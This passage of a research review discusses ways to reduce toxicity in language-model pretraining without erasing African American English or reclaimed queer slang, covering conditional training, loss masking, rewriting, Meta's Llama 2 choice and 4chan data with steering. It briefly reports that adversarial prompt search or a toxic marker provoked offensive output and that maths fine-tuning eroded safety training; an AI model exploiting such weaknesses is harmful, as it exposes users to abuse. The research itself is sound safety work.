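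A model learns to understand and write a dialect together during pretraining, because it learns by predicting text, and a model that predicts African American English (AAE) well can usually also write it. Developers can separate the two abilities later by training the chatbot to answer in standard English unless the user asks for something else. Loss masking might partly separate them during pretraining, since the model would process AAE passages without being trained to predict them. However, nobody seems to have tried this, and the model might also understand the dialect less well.

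Lower perplexity on AAE is only indirect evidence that a model will understand the tenant's question. Developers could test a remedy's effect on understanding directly by giving the model the same questions in AAE and in standard English and comparing the answers. People who speak AAE should decide whether a chatbot ever writes in it, though they may well disagree with one another.

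## Remedies that keep the text and change what the model learns from it

A developer can also keep offensive text in the corpus and change what training rewards, so that the model learns to recognise such language without learning to write it. A teenager who asks a chatbot whether a classmate's message is a threat needs a model trained on text that includes threats. Longpre and colleagues found that models trained on less toxic text were worse at recognising toxicity.

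These methods could also help preserve minority-group discussion, because a harmless comment that the classifier flags stays in the corpus in some form. How much the model learns from it depends on the method.

### Labelling text as good or bad

In conditional training, a developer puts a marker in front of each piece of text to record how a classifier scored it, and later runs the model with the marker for good text. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, did this in four steps:

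1. Split each document into sentences and score them with Detoxify.
2. Put a "good" marker before sentences with low toxicity scores and a "bad" marker before the rest.
3. Train a model on all of the text, including the markers.
4. Start with the "good" marker whenever the model writes.

The models had 124 million parameters and were trained on 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile. Text from an ordinarily trained model had an average Detoxify toxicity score of 0.0141, compared with 0.0011 after conditional training. Filtering also reduced toxicity well, but unlike conditional training, it made the model less accurate at predicting the last word of a passage.

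Detoxify both labelled the training text and scored the results, so these figures can't show its mistakes. If it rates reclaimed slurs as more toxic than they are, a model that learns to avoid them gets a better score.

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, wrote the labels in plain English. The researchers, at the chip maker NVIDIA, scored passages of 2,000 tokens with Perspective. They labelled most passages that scored 0.5 or more as toxic and most that scored below 0.1 as non-toxic, and left about 65% of all passages unlabelled. If Perspective misjudged a Reddit comment, the model might read:

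> This is a toxic post. Post: Ten years out and still the loudest dyke at the march.

On the *RealToxicityPrompts* test, putting a non-toxic label before each prompt cut the probability of at least one toxic continuation by 61%, while training on filtered text cut it by 17%. Most of the label's benefit disappeared when the researchers left it off the prompt. In a larger model, with 8.3 billion parameters, the label cut the probability by about 70% and filtering cut it by about 20%.

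*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* reports a later, less favourable test. The same kind of label lowered toxicity scores only from 31.2 to 30.1 on *RealToxicityPrompts*, although it more than halved them on ToxiGen, a set of statements about 13 minority groups.

The NVIDIA results also cast doubt on whether a model must train on toxic text to recognise it. Filtered models were slightly better than unfiltered ones at detecting offensive posts when Prabhumoye and colleagues replaced each toxic passage with a harmless one, but detection got 8% worse when they deleted whole toxic documents without replacing them. Some of the harm blamed on missing toxic text may therefore come from having less text overall.

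### What a "good" marker does to a group's language

Labelling preserves more of a model's ability to interpret text than of the range of text it writes. If a model has learned the labels perfectly and is run with the good marker, it writes as if the text labelled bad had been deleted. With the error rates of C4's word list, African American English (AAE) would fall from 1% of the corpus to 0.62% of the model's output, the same share as after filtering. But the model was also trained on the AAE documents labelled bad, so it may interpret users' messages better than a model trained on the filtered corpus.

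That could suit people who want a chatbot to understand AAE without imitating it. It works less well for identity mentions, because if "lesbian" appears mostly after the bad marker in the training data, the model may avoid the subject when a user asks about it.

Anyone who can choose the marker can also choose the toxic one, and Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that their model would then produce toxic text. Korbak and colleagues could still provoke offensive replies with the good marker, using another language model to search for prompts that worked. Toxicity was still rising after ten rounds of searching.

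*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a newer version in which the model reads an invented marker but never learns to predict it. When later trained on risky advice, this model behaved much more safely than one that had also learned to predict the marker. The paper does not establish why, and the result concerns risky advice, not slurs or dialect.

### Reading offensive sentences without learning to predict them

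Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, changed the loss itself. A classifier first marks each token as risky or ordinary. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, that token adds the following amount to the loss:

| Kind of token | Added to the loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | −ln p |
| Risky, masked version | 0 |
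| Risky, unlikelihood version | −ln(1 − p) |

Training raises p for ordinary tokens because doing so lowers the loss. The masked version does not push p up or down for risky tokens, and the unlikelihood version pushes it down. With the unlikelihood version, a risky token that the model gave a 90% probability adds 2.3 to the loss, while one it gave a 1% probability adds only 0.01.

In both versions, the model still reads the risky tokens as context. An invented example is the comment "Nobody asked you, dyke. She burst into tears and left the call." If the classifier marks the first sentence as risky, the model gets no reward for predicting the insult, but recognizing that the sentence was cruel helps it predict "tears".

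A model trained with masking learns much less from a comment when no ordinary sentence follows the risky one. If the classifier flags "Ten years out and still the loudest dyke at the march" and the comment ends there, the model learns nothing from it.

The masked version uses the same loss masking that Rathi and Radford used to make models worse at medicine. The results don't necessarily conflict, because Rathi and Radford's models could still recognise medical questions, and Wang and colleagues wanted to improve recognition.

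### A test on Reddit comments that Dolma would reject

Wang and colleagues tested their method on Reddit text. They took a nearly finished version of OLMo 1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters that Ai2 had trained on Dolma, and continued its training for 4 billion tokens. About 5% of those tokens came from 2023 Reddit documents that fail Dolma's toxicity filter. The table shows how Dolma's classifier scored the sentences in these documents.

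| Toxicity score of the sentence | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.0001 | 97 million | 46% |
| 0.0001 to 0.99 | 81 million | 38% |
| Above 0.99 | 34 million | 16% |

Nearly half of the text in these documents is in sentences that the classifier scores as almost certainly harmless. A filter that deletes whole documents would remove those sentences too.

The researchers trained each version three times. The model trained on all the Reddit text in the ordinary way generated significantly more toxic text than any other. The original OLMo, which had read none of these documents, generated the least but was worst at recognising toxic comments. Both selective versions recognised toxicity better than the ordinarily trained model. Adding only the harmless Reddit sentences did not improve recognition, so the improvement seems to come from reading the toxic ones. The selective versions kept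 their advantage after a short round of post-training.

Perplexity on harmless Reddit text was 17.14 for the masked version, 17.41 for ordinary training and 17.91 for the unlikelihood version. Penalising toxic sentences therefore made the model slightly worse at predicting harmless ones. Wang and colleagues had already limited the penalty to sentences scoring above 0.99, because penalising more of them degraded the model.

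Masking is probably the safer choice for queer slang. If the classifier flags a compliment by mistake, masking means the model learns less from it, while unlikelihood training teaches the model not to say it. The perplexity test would probably miss this damage because the study used the same classifier to separate harmless text from toxic text, so a reclaimed slur that was wrongly flagged would not be in the harmless test set.

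In a second experiment, the researchers trained OLMo on short biographies of invented authors, masking the loss on each author's name, and then asked it questions about those authors.

| Training | Answers that are fully correct | Answers that use an author's name |
|---|---|---|
| None on these biographies | 3.5% | 57.5% |
| Ordinary | 28.2% | 34.3% |
| Masked names | 20.8% | 4.1% |

The untrained model mostly copied names from the questions. The masked model learned a fair amount about people it hardly ever named, often calling them "he" or "she". This behavior is useful when the masked word is a slur that the model shouldn't repeat. But if a classifier flagged "dyke" throughout a corpus, a chatbot trained this way might be able to describe San Francisco's Dyke March yet avoid its name.

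### Rewriting offensive passages

Developers can also have a language model rewrite an offensive passage and train on the new version. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, designed such a system for old books and newspapers, where deleting every offensive text would leave too little to train on. Their classifier scores each text from 0 to 3 in five categories: race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, disability, and violence. The total decides what happens:

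- At 7 or more, Llama 3.1 rewrites the text.
- From 4 to 6, or when a single category scores 3 and the rest score 0, it adds a content warning.
- Below that, the text stays as it is.

No category can contribute more than 3 points, so a text must be offensive in at least three categories before the system rewrites it. A pamphlet that calls for hatred of Black people and scores zero in every other category keeps its wording and gets a warning. This is a cautious rule for historians, but Reddit developers would probably want something stricter for text that attacks only one group.

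The human raters ignored slurs and judged the beliefs that a text expressed. This idea is more promising for Reddit because a reclaimed slur would not by itself count against a comment. But the researchers checked the approach against only 15 human-rated passages, and they published results for the classifier, not for a language model trained on the rewritten text.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters each. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). They used Llama 3.1 to rewrite pages scoring 1 to 3 as explanations that put the material in context, in formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures. They turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then into educational articles about the harm.

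The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model complied with after safety training and further training on maths problems.

| Pretraining data | Complied |
|---|---|
| All pages, unchanged | 38.8% |
| Only pages scoring 0 | 43.8% |
| Pages scoring 0, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education articles | 20.0% |

The model trained only on the safest pages helped with harmful requests more often than the one trained on everything, which is evidence against strict filtering. Adding rewritten pages to the safest ones cut the rate by about 10 percentage points, and adding the refusals and moral education lowered it further. Marking unsafe text, as in conditional training, then brought it down to about 8%. The tests don't measure whether a model understands harmless minority-group discussion.

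One published example illustrates what rewriting can lose. The original page is a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynching of three Black men in Duluth, Minnesota, and it mentions that such postcards were popular souvenirs. Llama turned it into a conversation between a parent and a child. The opening explains that lynching was wrong and connected to racism, but it omits the city, the year and the fact that the victims were Black. It also puts the victims in trees, which the caption does not mention.

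The parent then blames a lack of respect for "people who are different from us". In the rewritten page, the parent therefore condemns racism but speaks to the child as someone outside the group that suffered it. The rest of the conversation, which is not in the published extract, may restore some facts, but a Black family would probably not explain this postcard in those words.

### Whether dialect survives a rewrite

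Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Data Refinement*, give a precise account of what a rewrite should achieve. For an original text x, the aim is to find a version y that passes a test h, such as containing no toxic language, and differs from x as little as possible:

minimise Δ(x, y), subject to h(y) = 1

The result depends on what Δ, the measure of difference, includes. A model could rewrite a comment such as "That bitch been funny, y'all just late" as "She has been funny for a long time, and people are only noticing now." If Δ includes only facts, this is an excellent rewrite. If Δ also includes dialect and affection, the rewrite loses most of what the comment conveyed.

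In practice, Jiang and colleagues at Google DeepMind give a language model written instructions instead of calculating Δ. Arnett and colleagues told their model to stay close to the original style, tone and word choice. The instruction is sensible, but there is good reason to doubt that models can follow it for text in African American English (AAE).

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that all six open models tested favoured standard American English, even when the user wrote in African American English (AAE). Adjusting the models' internal calculations reduced this preference more than instructions did. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Deas and others in which models that converted text between AAE and mainstream English routinely lost the text's meaning and tone.

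Asking a model to preserve the dialect could also produce caricature. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier research reporting that models often make grammatical mistakes and reinforce stereotypes when they try to use such dialects.

None of this research tested rewriting on flagged Reddit comments, but it suggests that rewriting usually does less damage than deletion to text *about* a minority group, because the subject survives. It also suggests that rewriting may do almost as much damage as deletion to text written in the group's own dialect. The usual audits could miss this damage because they look for identity mentions. For example, changing "the loudest dyke at the march" to "the most outspoken lesbian at the march" removes a reclaimed slur but keeps the identity mention.

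A newer rewriting method, *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), has the same gap. It measures toxicity with ToxiGen and general ability with MMLU, a set of exam questions. Neither test would show whether the rewriting had removed a dialect.

Rewriting also takes a lot of computing power. Jiang and colleagues estimate that, at worst, it takes about a third as much as training a model on the same data. A developer could reduce this by rewriting only flagged passages and reusing the results for later models.

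### Meta's decision on Llama 2

The simplest alternative is to leave the text alone and correct the model in post-training. Meta did this with its Llama 2 models. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta did no additional filtering of its datasets, to avoid "accidental demographic erasure", the removal of some groups' text along with the toxic material. Meta also expected this to make the models more useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech, and found that they needed fewer examples during safety training.

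Meta's decision is evidence that a large developer took the risk seriously. Meta cited earlier studies for this, including the one by Welbl and colleagues, but did not report training a filtered Llama 2 for comparison, so its decision does not show what filtering would have erased.

Keeping all the text doesn't make a corpus balanced if people write less about some groups in the first place. Of the documents with gendered pronouns, 51% contained "he" or its other forms, compared with 28% for "she".

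Toxic text seemed to be rare in Llama 2's data, with a classifier scoring only about 0.2% of documents at 0.5 or higher. However, Meta calculated each document's score by averaging the scores of its lines, so a few abusive lines in a long, polite document would hardly affect its score.

Before safety training, the Llama 2 models produced toxic text in 21% to 26% of ToxiGen tests, about the same as the first Llama models (22% to 23%). The smallest Falcon model, from another developer, produced it in 14.5%. Meta suggested that its light filtering might explain why Llama 2 did no better than its rivals.

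Meta warned developers to add safety measures before deploying the base models, which have had no post-training, but nothing in the models enforces this. Developers can also undo some of a model's safety training by accident. When Maini and colleagues trained a conventional model further on ordinary maths problems, the share of harmful requests it complied with nearly quadrupled. Models whose pretraining data they had changed were much less affected. Relying on post-training is riskier for a company that publishes its model for anyone to alter than for one that keeps its model on its own servers.

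### Adding 4chan posts on purpose

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* extends the argument for post-training. The researchers trained models of about 1 billion parameters on C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and raised 4chan's share from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points, training two models at each step.

To steer the models, they then trained simple classifiers on the numbers inside each model to find which parts best distinguished toxic text from harmless text. While the model wrote, they shifted the 30 best parts away from toxicity. The table gives average toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100 and the loss on OpenWebText, which rises if steering damages ordinary prediction.

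| Training data and steering | ToxiGen | *RealToxicityPrompts* | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only, none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only, medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only, strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Before steering, the 4chan model was clearly more toxic than the C4 model. With weak steering, it was less toxic on both tests than the C4 model with medium steering, and its loss was also lower. Strong steering produced the lowest toxicity scores, but it raised the 4chan model's loss by 0.61, which means 84% higher perplexity.

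Of the proportions of 4chan text tested, 10% worked best. Above that, toxicity after steering rose again, though it stayed below that of the C4 model. The researchers advise developers to find the right proportion by experiment, since it may differ for larger models and corpora.

With more common kinds of post-training, the benefit of including 4chan data in pretraining varied a good deal. When models were trained on example answers, making 4chan 10% of the data lowered the ToxiGen score only from 39.3 to 37.6. With direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, it lowered the score from 38.9 to 27.5.

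The proposed explanation is that a model represents a concept as a direction in its internal numbers. If vᵢ is the direction for one concept, of length 1, its entanglement with the others is

Eᵢ = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

An entanglement of 0 means that steering along vᵢ leaves the other concepts unchanged, while 1 means that it moves at least one of them as much as the intended concept. In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, the researchers found that rare patterns were more entangled than common ones, and became less so as their share of the data grew. Training a model on more abuse may likewise help it separate abuse from other concepts.

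For minority-group text, this reasoning suggests adding ordinary conversation from the groups themselves rather than 4chan posts. If the training data contains few friendly uses of "dyke", the model's directions for abuse and for lesbian slang may overlap, and steering away from abuse would also suppress the slang. Conversation from lesbian communities seems more likely to separate the two directions than more insults would.

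The 4chan experiment can't settle this, because its results don't report harmless text by or about each group separately. There is evidence for the risk from PPLM, which also changes a model's internal calculations as it generates text. PPLM raised GPT-2's perplexity far more on harmless tweets with identity mentions than on tweets in White-aligned English.
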